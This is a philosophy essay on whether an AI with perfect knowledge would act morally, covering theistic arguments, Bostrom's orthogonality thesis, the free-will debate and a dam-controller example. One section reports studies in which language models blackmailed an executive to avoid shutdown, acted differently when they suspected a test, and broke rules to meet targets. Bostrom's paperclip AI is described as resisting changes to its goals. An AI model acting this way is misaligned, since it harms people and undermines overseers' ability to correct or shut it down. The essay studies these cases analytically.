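The philosopher of religion Richard Swinburne argues that a being with enough knowledge and freedom would have to be good. *God's Moral Goodness* (Swinburne 2022) gives a version of the argument that we can set out in five steps.

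1. An all-powerful being would know which of the acts open to it are good and which are better than others.
2. Believing that an act is good entails having some motivation to do it, and believing that it is better than another entails having more motivation to do it.
3. People sometimes act against these beliefs because they have non-rational inclinations that they did not choose.
4. An all-powerful being would have no such inclinations.
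5. It would therefore always do the best act if there was one, or one of the equal best if several tied. If there was a better act for every act it could do, as when more stars are always better, it would do a good one.

Swinburne sets the controller's desires, *d*, to 0, so even a small moral motivation is enough for it to do what it believes is right. Step 2 of his argument depends on internalism, which the amoralist calls into question. The argument also assumes that a being without unchosen inclinations would have no other motives that compete with its moral beliefs.

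An earlier version of the argument, from Swinburne's book *The Coherence of Theism*, applies to any person who is omniscient and perfectly free. *Swinburne on the Perfect Goodness of God* (Bowen 2012) includes an email exchange in which Swinburne approved a reconstruction of it. In that reconstruction, a perfectly free person does whatever he believes to be best because of his own nature. Omniscience ensures only that his beliefs are true, and the premise about freedom explains why he acts on them. An AI could have full information and still not be free in this sense, because its training or its designers would give it goals that it did not choose. These goals could work like the inclinations that Swinburne blames for human wrongdoing.

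Murphy (2022), in *God is Not Best-Acting*, accepts for the sake of argument that a being like Swinburne's would do whatever it knew it morally ought to do, but he denies that there are any truths about what God morally ought to do. An agent's reasons depend partly on what the agent is like, and God is very unlike us. Followers of Hobbes explain our reasons to care for others by our vulnerability and our need for each other. Followers of Hume appeal to our psychological dispositions, Kantians to the fact that each of us is one person among others, and Aristotelians to what makes a member of our species excellent. Murphy argues that none of these explanations applies to God.

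Someone could extend this argument to an AI very unlike a human. It might know everything about what people ought to do and correctly conclude that none of it applied to itself. But the comparison with God is imperfect, since even a very powerful AI would be somewhat vulnerable and dependent: people can switch it off, and it needs electricity. Murphy's other explanations would also need separate answers for an AI.

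### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defends the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He says we can easily conceive of an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

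Bostrom's orthogonality thesis depends on his definition of intelligence as something like "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He illustrates this with an imaginary man from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, who cares about his future pains and pleasures except those that will happen on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational, but Bostrom points out that the man could still be excellent at planning, and so could be highly intelligent.

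*Bostrom on superintelligence 1* (2014) describes the "motivating belief objection", which holds that some true beliefs may necessarily motivate whoever has them, and that more intelligent agents may have more true beliefs. If moral truths are of this kind, a sufficiently intelligent being would discover them and acquire the goals that go with them. Many combinations of intelligence and goals would then be impossible.

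Bostrom could answer by agreeing with Hume that beliefs alone don't motivate, but he doesn't think the orthogonality thesis requires this. Even if beliefs can motivate, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them. It might have no clear equivalent of human beliefs and desires. Or it might be a brilliant planner and still lack some faculty it needs to fully comprehend moral facts. He therefore says the thesis could be true even if moral facts motivate everyone who fully comprehends them. But an agent that fully comprehends moral facts doesn't lack that faculty. If those facts gave it a motive that overrode all others, it would act well, and this would be consistent with the orthogonality thesis as Bostrom defines it.

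Peter Singer suggests in *The Most Good You Can Do* (2015) that superintelligent beings might do the most good they can even without any special effort on our part. He makes this conditional on there being some validity to the argument that beings that are better at reasoning may be better able to take an impartial ethical standpoint. But a being that can take an impartial standpoint may still not act on it, just as a judge can see a dispute impartially and still take a bribe.

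Wolfhart Totschnig, in *The problem of superintelligence* (2019), disputes the orthogonality thesis more directly. He argues that a superintelligence would pursue a goal that made sense given its understanding of the world and itself. If there are objective facts about what agents ought to do, he expects it to discover them and set its goals by them. If there are no such facts, he thinks its goals might come from its own evolution and be quite different from ours, or it might choose a goal arbitrarily or do nothing.

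Bostrom gives a reason an agent might refuse such a change. An AI that wants paperclips will judge a proposed new goal by how many paperclips would result from adopting it. If it came to care about people instead, it would make fewer paperclips, so it has a reason to keep its present goal. Bostrom allows exceptions, including an agent that already wants to become compassionate and one that adopts the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it. Totschnig's argument works for an agent that wants its final goals to make sense, but intelligence in Bostrom's sense may not give an agent that wish.

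### The argument from enough knowledge

In an essay on conscious agents, Campolo tries to explain how knowledge could produce moral motivation in an agent that starts without it. We can summarize the argument in six steps.

1. The agent can feel good and bad, and it can tell what it does from what happens to it.
2. It learns from experience and reasoning, and what it learns can change how it acts.
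3. True beliefs are usually more useful than false ones, so it learns to acquire reliable beliefs and to act on them.
4. It knows what suffering feels like, and it knows that others can suffer too.
5. To an agent that knows this and acts on its reliable beliefs, good and bad experiences seem to matter more than anything else, whoever has them.
6. With enough knowledge, it therefore acts morally.

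The conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because Campolo's agent need not always do what is morally best. It has to take others' experiences into account fairly impartially, for reasons it has worked out itself. This mostly means avoiding what almost everyone would recognise as very bad, such as killing many people for fun.

The first two steps limit the argument to a certain kind of agent, and the fourth is plausible for such agents. The third is more doubtful. An agent that learns from reward has an incentive to act on true beliefs about what will be rewarding. It has an incentive to act on true beliefs about what is better for strangers only if helping strangers is also rewarding. Campolo defines a rational agent as one that does X when it has reliably learned that X is better than Y. The argument from usefulness supports this definition only if "better" means better for achieving what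 the agent already wants.

Campolo supports the fifth step with a thought experiment. You know that you will soon suffer a great deal unless you push a button. You are not afraid, so your decision to push it comes from reasoning about the suffering. In a second case, a stranger will suffer instead. You feel no empathy for the stranger and no pleasure in their pain, and you will face neither guilt nor punishment if you don't push the button. Campolo expects most readers to push it in both cases, and takes this as a sign that they use the same reasoning in both.

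But many people who would push the button for the stranger already care about strangers, and removing their feelings of empathy from the story doesn't remove their values. An egoist could push it in the first case and not in the second without being wrong about how either person would feel. He would say the cases differ because the suffering in the first will be his own. Lewis's example of the two gods shows that knowing which person one is can affect what one does. Thomas Nagel argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that someone who fully recognises that he is one person among others will treat another person's pain as a reason to act. If Nagel is right, the egoist is making a mistake in practical reasoning, but learning more facts about suffering wouldn't correct it.

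Cruel people are a harder case, because a torturer who knew more about pain could cause more of it. Campolo replies that nobody has anything like the knowledge the argument requires, and asks whether the most immoral person you can think of would stay the same after a week of the worst experiences any human has had. That person might change, but trauma could change them, as a blow to the head can, so the change would not show that what they learned was responsible.

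Campolo also gives a simpler version of the idea, that nobody who knew everything about how experiences feel could think a world of happy people is worse than an otherwise equal world where everyone is always depressed. This is plausible, but an agent that accepts it could still act differently because it wants something else more. The controller could agree that the happier world is better and still protect the turbines.

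### Doubts about nihilism

A knowledgeable agent might instead conclude that nothing matters, a view known as nihilism. Campolo's answer resembles an argument in Michael Huemer's *An Ontological Proof of Moral Realism* (2013). Suppose the agent gives a probability *p* to the view that suffering matters, and 1 − *p* to nihilism. If suffering matters, pushing the button for the stranger has a value of *V*. If nihilism is true, it has a value of 0, and so does doing nothing. The expected value of pushing the button is therefore

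*p* × *V* + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *pV*,

which is above 0 however small *p* is. If *V* is 100 and *p* is only 0.001, pushing is worth 0.1 and not pushing is worth nothing.

The calculation works only if nihilism is the only alternative. If the agent gives a probability *q* to the view that the stranger's suffering is good, the expected value becomes *pV* − *qV*, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *q*. Campolo thinks moral views deserve a higher probability than views that value something like grains of sand. But an unlikely view can still determine the choice if its stakes are high enough. Suppose *p* is 0.9, so that pushing the button has an expected value of 90, and there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that piling up grains of sand instead would be worth 100 million. Piling up sand then has an expected value of 1,000.

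This argument is relevant only to agents that are still learning. A perfectly informed agent that knows the moral truths can't use it, because such an agent has no doubts about nihilism. It knows either that nihilism is true, in which case *p* is 0 and every act is worth 0, or that nihilism is false, in which case it already knows what matters.

The argument also assumes that the agent wants to do what might matter. *pV* is the moral value the agent can expect from an act. An agent that wants only sand can calculate *pV* correctly and still not act on it.

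Campolo uses a similar argument against the possibility that agents with different built-in biases would never agree about what matters. An agent that understood its biases could rewrite them, so it would have to ask whether they were better than others. If it thought no biases were better, the chance that it was wrong would give it a reason to choose biases that let it act morally. But an agent can also judge its biases by its present goals, as Bostrom's paperclip AI would, without claiming that those biases are better in any other sense.

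### The stamp collector

A reader of the essay made this objection with an imaginary stamp-collecting machine that is connected to the internet and has a perfectly accurate model of reality. It calculates how many stamps each possible sequence of messages would bring in, then sends the sequence that would bring in the most. By definition, it knows all the moral facts, including that stamps are not very important. It also knows how to rewrite itself and how many stamps it would get by doing so. The reader argued that Campolo assumes the conclusion by expecting such an agent to choose its biases for moral reasons rather than according to its current biases.

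Campolo replied that the essay is about conscious agents, and that the stamp collector could exist if it were not conscious. Knowledge doesn't seem to affect its behavior the way it affects a conscious agent's, and it may not think anything is important. A conscious stamp collector with enough knowledge would eventually ask itself why it was collecting stamps and whether anything was worth doing, and would end up acting morally. Campolo added that if the essay's argument is wrong, the mistake is most likely in how it separates conscious agents from everything else.

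This reply means giving up the claim that any AI with all the information would do what is morally best. An unconscious AI that collects stamps might flood both valleys to get paper from the trees on the hills, and Campolo agrees that more knowledge would not necessarily stop it.

The reply is also incomplete for conscious machines. Suppose we add feelings to the stamp collector, so that it enjoys getting stamps and suffers when it loses them, but leave its rule for choosing messages unchanged. It would know from experience what suffering is like, but it would still send whatever messages lead to the most stamps. Campolo could answer that it isn't an agent in the required sense, because its conclusions about what matters have no effect on what it does. But then consciousness is not enough, because the agent must also be built to act on those conclusions. The amoralist lacks this link between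 judgment and action.

Campolo also considers a weaker claim, that only some agents would act morally once they knew enough. This is easier to believe, since some people seem to do good because they have concluded that it matters. Designers would still have to find out what makes an agent act morally once it knows enough.

### Models that call an act wrong and do it

Language models have shown behavior that looks like weakness of will or amoralism. In *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), the AI company Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in fictional workplaces. In one test, a model managed a company's email and could send messages on its own. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

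Some models wrote out their reasoning before acting. Grok 3 Beta, for example, described using the affair as risky and unethical, but concluded that it might be the most effective way to avoid being wiped. The percentages count every attempt at blackmail, whether or not the model had called it wrong, so they don't measure how often models acted against a stated moral judgment. Explicit instructions not to use personal information as leverage made blackmail less common but did not eliminate it.

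Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, came closer to testing this. They gave 12 models 40 work tasks with performance targets that a model could meet by breaking an ethical, legal or safety rule. In the December 2025 version, the share of cases in which a model broke a rule to meet its target ranged from 1.3% to 71.4%, and nine of the 12 models fell between 30% and 50%. When the researchers asked the same models to assess these actions separately, the models often recognised them as unethical.

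The results show that a system can produce correct moral assessments without acting on them. They are much weaker evidence about what a perfectly informed agent would do, because the models had only a few emails and files to work from, and some may have suspected that the situation was not real. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive 55.1% of the time when it stated that it thought the blackmail scenario was real, compared with 6.5% when it stated that it was in a test. Neither study tested whether a model's behavior improved as it received more information.

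It is also unclear whether a model that writes "this is unethical" has made a moral judgment. It may be using "unethical" in Hare's "inverted commas" sense, to repeat what people usually say about blackmail. Or it may mean that blackmail is wrong in general but justified this time, in which case it is not acting against its overall judgment. An internalist can therefore accept these results and still deny that the models knew what was right and didn't care.

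Good behavior would be just as hard to interpret. Campolo says that evidence for the essay's claim would come from an AI that began to act morally as it learned, without anyone having given it moral directives. Today's language models learn from text full of people's moral opinions, and developers then train them to behave in certain ways. A model that refused to blackmail the executive might be refusing because of that training, regardless of what it knew about suffering.

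## Determinism and the ability to do otherwise

If engineers rerun the dam controller's decision with the same program, starting state and forecast, it will release the water east every time. One could object that the controller never chooses anything, and so can't choose the best option, because its output follows from its code and inputs. If determinism is true, a person's acts follow in the same way from the distant past and the laws of nature, so the objection would apply to people too.

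This objection applies even if nobody, including the controller, knows what the controller will do. Making the controller unpredictable wouldn't answer the objection, since Ismael's contrary box is deterministic too.

One simple program always prints "east". Another compares how many people each release would kill and prints the option with fewer deaths.

| Forecast | Fixed program | Comparing program |
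|---|---|---|
| Releasing east kills 0, releasing west kills 100 | East | East |
| Releasing east kills 100, releasing west kills 0 | East | West |

With the first forecast, both programs print "east" in every replay. But only the comparing program would have printed "west" if the danger had been in the east. Compatibilists, who think an agent can act freely even if its acts are determined, believe differences like this matter. Incompatibilists reply that neither program could have done anything else.

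### The consequence argument

The best-known argument for incompatibilism starts from the idea that our acts are consequences of the laws of nature and the remote past, neither of which is up to us. In *The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism*, van Inwagen (1975) imagines a judge who can stop an execution by raising his hand at a certain time. After thinking it over calmly, the judge keeps his hand down and the prisoner dies. Nobody has drugged, hypnotised or threatened the judge.

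Let P₀ be a complete description of the world at some moment before the judge was born, L all the laws of physics, and P a complete description of the world when he could have raised his hand. Someone can "render a proposition false" if he has the power to bring about conditions in which it would be false.

1. If determinism is true, P₀ and L together entail P.
2. If the judge had raised his hand, P would be false.
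3. So if he could have raised it, he could have rendered P false.
4. If he could have rendered P false, and P₀ and L entail P, he could have rendered the combination of P₀ and L false.
5. If he could have rendered that combination false, he could have rendered L false.
6. He could not have rendered L false.
7. Therefore, if determinism is true, he could not have raised his hand.

Step 5 relies on the fact that P₀ is about a time before the judge was born. Van Inwagen illustrates this step with the combined claim that the Spanish Armada was defeated in 1588 and that he himself never visits Alaska. He can do nothing about the Armada, so he can make the combined claim false only by going to Alaska. For step 6, he imagines a physicist who could build a machine that sends protons at twice the speed of light. Even if the physicist never builds it, "nothing travels faster than light" can't be a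 law, because nobody is able to make a law false.

The same argument applies to the controller, because it doesn't depend on the judge being human. If we replace the judge's birth with the controller's manufacture, and raising his hand with releasing west, the conclusion is that the controller could not have released west.

Van Inwagen later gave another version, which uses a rule called Beta. Under Beta, if nobody has any choice about whether *p* is true, or about whether *q* is true if *p* is, then nobody has any choice about whether *q* is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* describes a counterexample that Thomas McKay and David Johnson published in 1996. Suppose nobody tosses a certain fair coin, although someone could have. Nobody had a choice about whether it failed to land heads, because tossing it would not have guaranteed heads. The same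 is true of tails. Beta then implies that nobody had a choice about whether it landed neither heads nor tails. But someone did have a choice, because tossing the coin would have made it land on one or the other.

Van Inwagen conceded that Beta was invalid and changed what "no choice" means. Under the new definition, nobody has a choice about *p* only if nobody can do anything that might make *p* false. The coin is no longer a counterexample, because tossing it might have produced heads, so compatibilists need a different objection to the argument.

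### Whether anyone could act wrongly

Philosophers usually discuss free will in connection with blame, but determinism may also threaten obligation. Ishtiyaque Haji argues for this in *Deontic Morality and Control* (2002), starting from the principle that "ought" implies "can".

1. If an agent ought to do something, it can do it.
2. If an act is wrong, the agent ought to refrain from it.
3. So if an act is wrong, the agent can refrain from it.
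4. If determinism is true and van Inwagen is right, no agent can refrain from anything it does.
5. No act that anyone performs is therefore wrong.

Haji thinks that obligatory acts also require the ability to do otherwise. If he is right, the controller that saves 100 people by releasing east had no obligation to do so, because it could not have done anything else.

If every agent has only one option, every agent does the best it can, including a controller that floods the western valley out of spite. It would then be true that a perfectly informed agent always chooses the best action available to it, but only because every agent does, however little it knows.

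Derk Pereboom thinks that nobody has the kind of free will needed to deserve praise or blame, but he replies in *Living without Free Will* (2001) that much of morality would survive without it. We can judge one act better than another even if the agent could have done only one of them. A flooded valley is bad whether or not the controller could have prevented it. In *Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* (2014), he adds that "ought" can be used to recommend an act as well as to demand it. Telling a controller that it ought to have released water to the east can make sense as a recommendation, since it may change what the controller does in the next storm.

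Pereboom's reply makes a version of the inference meaningful again. We can ask whether an informed agent does the best of the acts we can describe, whether or not it was able to do the others. Constraints are harder to restate because, if no act is wrong, a defender of constraints can't call it wrong to electrocute the engineer. She has to say that it is a worse thing to do, even though it has a better outcome.

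### What "able" means

According to a theory that David Lewis and Angelika Kratzer developed, saying that someone can do something means that doing it is compatible with certain facts, and the context determines which facts count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a native Estonian speaker who can speak Finnish in the sense that she could easily learn it, but not in the sense that matters to someone who needs an interpreter. Similarly, the controller can release west given that the gate works and the power is on, but not given every fact about the past and the laws of nature.

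Van Inwagen denies that this dissolves the dispute. He thinks both sides use "able" as ordinary people do when deciding what to do, and that one side is mistaken.

Lewis answered the consequence argument directly in *Are We Free to Break the Laws?* (1981), by distinguishing two claims about what an agent is able to do:

- **Weak:** The controller was able to do something such that, if it had done it, a law would have been broken.
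- **Strong:** The controller was able to do something that would itself have broken a law, or would have caused an event that did.

Lewis accepts the weak claim and rejects the strong one. On his theory of counterfactuals, if the controller had released west, the past would have been the same until shortly before its decision. Then some tiny event, such as one extra signal in a circuit, would have broken the actual laws. This event would have come before the release, so the release would not have caused it.

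On Lewis's view, van Inwagen's argument fails in either sense of "render false". In the weak sense step 6 is false, because the controller could have done something that would have required a broken law. In the strong sense step 5 is false. The combination of P₀ and L entails that the gate stays shut, so releasing west would itself have falsified that combination, but it would not itself have falsified L. The physicist's machine is different, because the protons themselves would break the law.

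Lewis shows that a compatibilist doesn't have to credit anyone with the power to break laws of nature. Incompatibilists still find even the weak ability hard to believe in, since they think we can do only what is consistent with the actual past and laws. A compatibilist can answer that using an ability always depends partly on things outside an agent's control. For example, the controller can't open a gate during a power cut, but this doesn't mean it lacks the ability when the power is on.

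In *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, Beebee (2018) defends Lewis against van Inwagen but argues that Lewis has a different problem: given his own view of what laws are, he can't rule out that people are able to perform miracles. Her remedy is a broadly conditional account of abilities. In the simplest conditional account, an agent can do whatever it would succeed in doing if it tried. Lewis later sketched another account, which Beebee, Svedberg and Whittle explain in *Nihil Obstat*. In that account, an agent is able to do something if and only if no obstacle, such as a jammed gate, stands in the way.

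The simplest conditional account is too permissive. It implies that the fixed program could have released west, because the gate would have opened if the program had sent that command, even though nothing in its code could ever make it do so. Many compatibilists therefore also require that an agent's choices depend on its reasons. The comparing program meets this requirement in a basic way, because it would have released west if the death tolls had been reversed. But it can't evaluate whether counting deaths is the right standard. Compatibilists often regard the ability to evaluate and revise one's reasons as part of what makes adult humans freer than young children, and a program that only compares two numbers lacks this ability.

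### Options for agents rather than particles

The philosopher Christian List accepts that free will requires more than one possible course of action, but denies that determinism rules this out. In *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, List (2011) argues that what is possible for particles differs from what is possible for agents. Physics describes the exact state of every particle. Theories of action describe agents in less detail, in terms of beliefs, goals and surroundings, so many exact physical states fit the same description of an agent.

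The following example has three possible physical states at noon.

| Exact physical state at noon | Description as an agent | Act at six |
|---|---|---|
| A | Comparing the two valleys | Releases east |
| B | Comparing the two valleys | Releases west |
| C | Shut down for repairs | None |

Each exact state has only one future, so the physics is deterministic. But the description "comparing the two valleys" fits both state A and state B, which lead to different acts. The controller, described as an agent, therefore has two possible futures, even if it is actually in state A. List thinks we should use this description when we ask what an agent can do, because theories of action explain behavior better than particle physics does.

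Critics think List separates the two levels too sharply. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, uses a probabilistic model, based on assumptions he says List is committed to, to argue that physical determinism makes it impossible for agents to do otherwise. *Compatibilist Libertarianism* uses a case involving an atomic slit to argue that physical details can affect what an agent can do. The objection is especially pressing for a perfectly informed controller, which would know that it was in state A. List can reply that an agent's options depend on the right level of description, not on what anyone knows.

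Computers raise a further difficulty because engineers design digital circuits so that small physical differences don't affect the result. Suppose we describe the comparing program as having a forecast of 0 deaths in the east and 100 in the west, and choosing the option with fewer deaths. Every physical state that fits this description leads it to release east. Releasing west is possible only on a vaguer description, such as "has a forecast and can operate both gates". So whether the program has options in List's sense depends on how much of its reasoning we include in the description.

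The same difficulty arises for people with firm values. Martin Luther reportedly told his accusers that he could do no other than stand by his criticism of the Catholic Church. List thinks Luther could have backed down, but only by betraying his values. List and Rabinowicz (2011) note in *Two Intuitions about Free Will* that people expect an agent to endorse its free choices, not just pick them at random. If a controller that always endorses the best act could really release west, it could do something it did not endorse.

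In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2024) applies his approach to machines. He counts a system as having free will if it acts on goals and beliefs, has alternatives to choose from, and its goals and beliefs cause its actions. He does not require its algorithms to be indeterministic. In his view, we should credit a system with these capacities if doing so explains its behavior well. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, Frank Martela studied two agents that run on large language models and found that both meet all three conditions. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* criticizes List's view and cites evidence that people ascribe free will to robots only if they presume the robots are conscious.

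### A being that cannot do wrong

Many theists believe that God is good in every possible world and so cannot do wrong. If a choice is free only when the agent could have done wrong, God's good acts are not free. In *What Is So Good about Moral Freedom?* (2000), the philosopher Wes Morriston asks why the freedom to choose between good and evil should be so valuable in humans if God is no worse for lacking it.

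In a later paper, Morriston argues that a being that must be good can't be all-powerful. *Omnipotence and necessary moral perfection are compatible* (Mawson 2002) sets out the argument and replies to it. Roughly, an all-powerful being can bring about anything we can describe without contradiction. This includes the malicious torture of an innocent child, which a necessarily good being could never bring about. Morriston also imagines a being, D, that can't bring itself to cause anything good, such as a sunset or a baby's smile, unless some greater evil requires it. We would not call D all-powerful, and Morriston sees no reason to judge God differently.

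Mawson replies, adapting Thomas Aquinas, that being able to choose evil is a weakness. Aquinas traced wrongdoing to ignorance or weakness of will. Mawson adds a third source, using the example of a man who calmly pushes his wife off their yacht to collect her life insurance and live with someone else. The man knows murder is wrong, and no desire overwhelms him, but he thinks his reasons for wanting to be happy outweigh his moral reasons. An all-powerful being would never face this choice, because it could get anything it reasonably wanted without doing wrong.

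This is a good reply to Morriston if moral reasons are always strong enough to make wrongdoing unreasonable for such a being. The reply doesn't extend to a perfectly informed AI, whose power is limited. An AI controller that can save its owner's turbines only by flooding a valley is in the same position as the man on the yacht. Mawson thinks the man is mistaken because our ultimate good is communion with God, which nobody can reach by doing wrong. Without that religious premise, the controller could know everything relevant and still have a reason to flood the valley.

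### Doing the best and deserving credit

A deterministic agent can reliably do the best act. The comparing program releases the water on the safer side in every storm for which its forecast is correct. Giving it a real chance of doing otherwise, with the same forecast and goals, would make it worse. If it had a 1 in 200 chance of choosing the wrong gate, it would choose wrongly about five times in 1,000 storms and kill about 500 people. But determinism does not make an agent good. The fixed program is also deterministic, and it floods the eastern valley whenever the storm breaks there.

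Whether an agent deserves credit for doing the best act is a separate question. In 1969 Harry Frankfurt argued that moral responsibility does not require the ability to do otherwise. To adapt his example to the dam, suppose a technician secretly installs a chip that will force the controller to release east if it is about to release west. The controller releases east on its own to save the people in the west, so the chip does nothing, even though it made releasing west impossible. If a person in this position would deserve credit, being unable to do otherwise does not by itself rule out credit.

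Susan Wolf thinks the freedom that responsibility requires is the ability to act in accordance with "the True and the Good". Someone who can't bring herself to walk away from a drowning child, because she understands so clearly why she should help, has this ability and can deserve praise for helping. But Wolf thinks someone who does wrong deserves blame only if she could have done better.

An AI's origin gives another reason to doubt that it deserves credit. In an example by Alfred Mele, the goddess Diana knows the deterministic laws and the state of the whole universe. She creates a fertilised egg because she has calculated that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will perform a certain act 30 years later after thinking about it rationally. Many people feel that Ernie does not act freely. But suppose another man, Bert, is physically identical to Ernie and acts in the same circumstances for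 the same reasons, although nobody designed him. Incompatibilists argue that if Ernie is not free, neither is Bert or anyone else in a deterministic world. Compatibilists reply that Bert seems free by every ordinary test, so Ernie is free too. Both sides can agree that Ernie will do exactly what Diana planned, whether or not he deserves credit for it. Engineers who train a controller to protect people are in a position somewhat like Diana's, although they know far less about what it will do.
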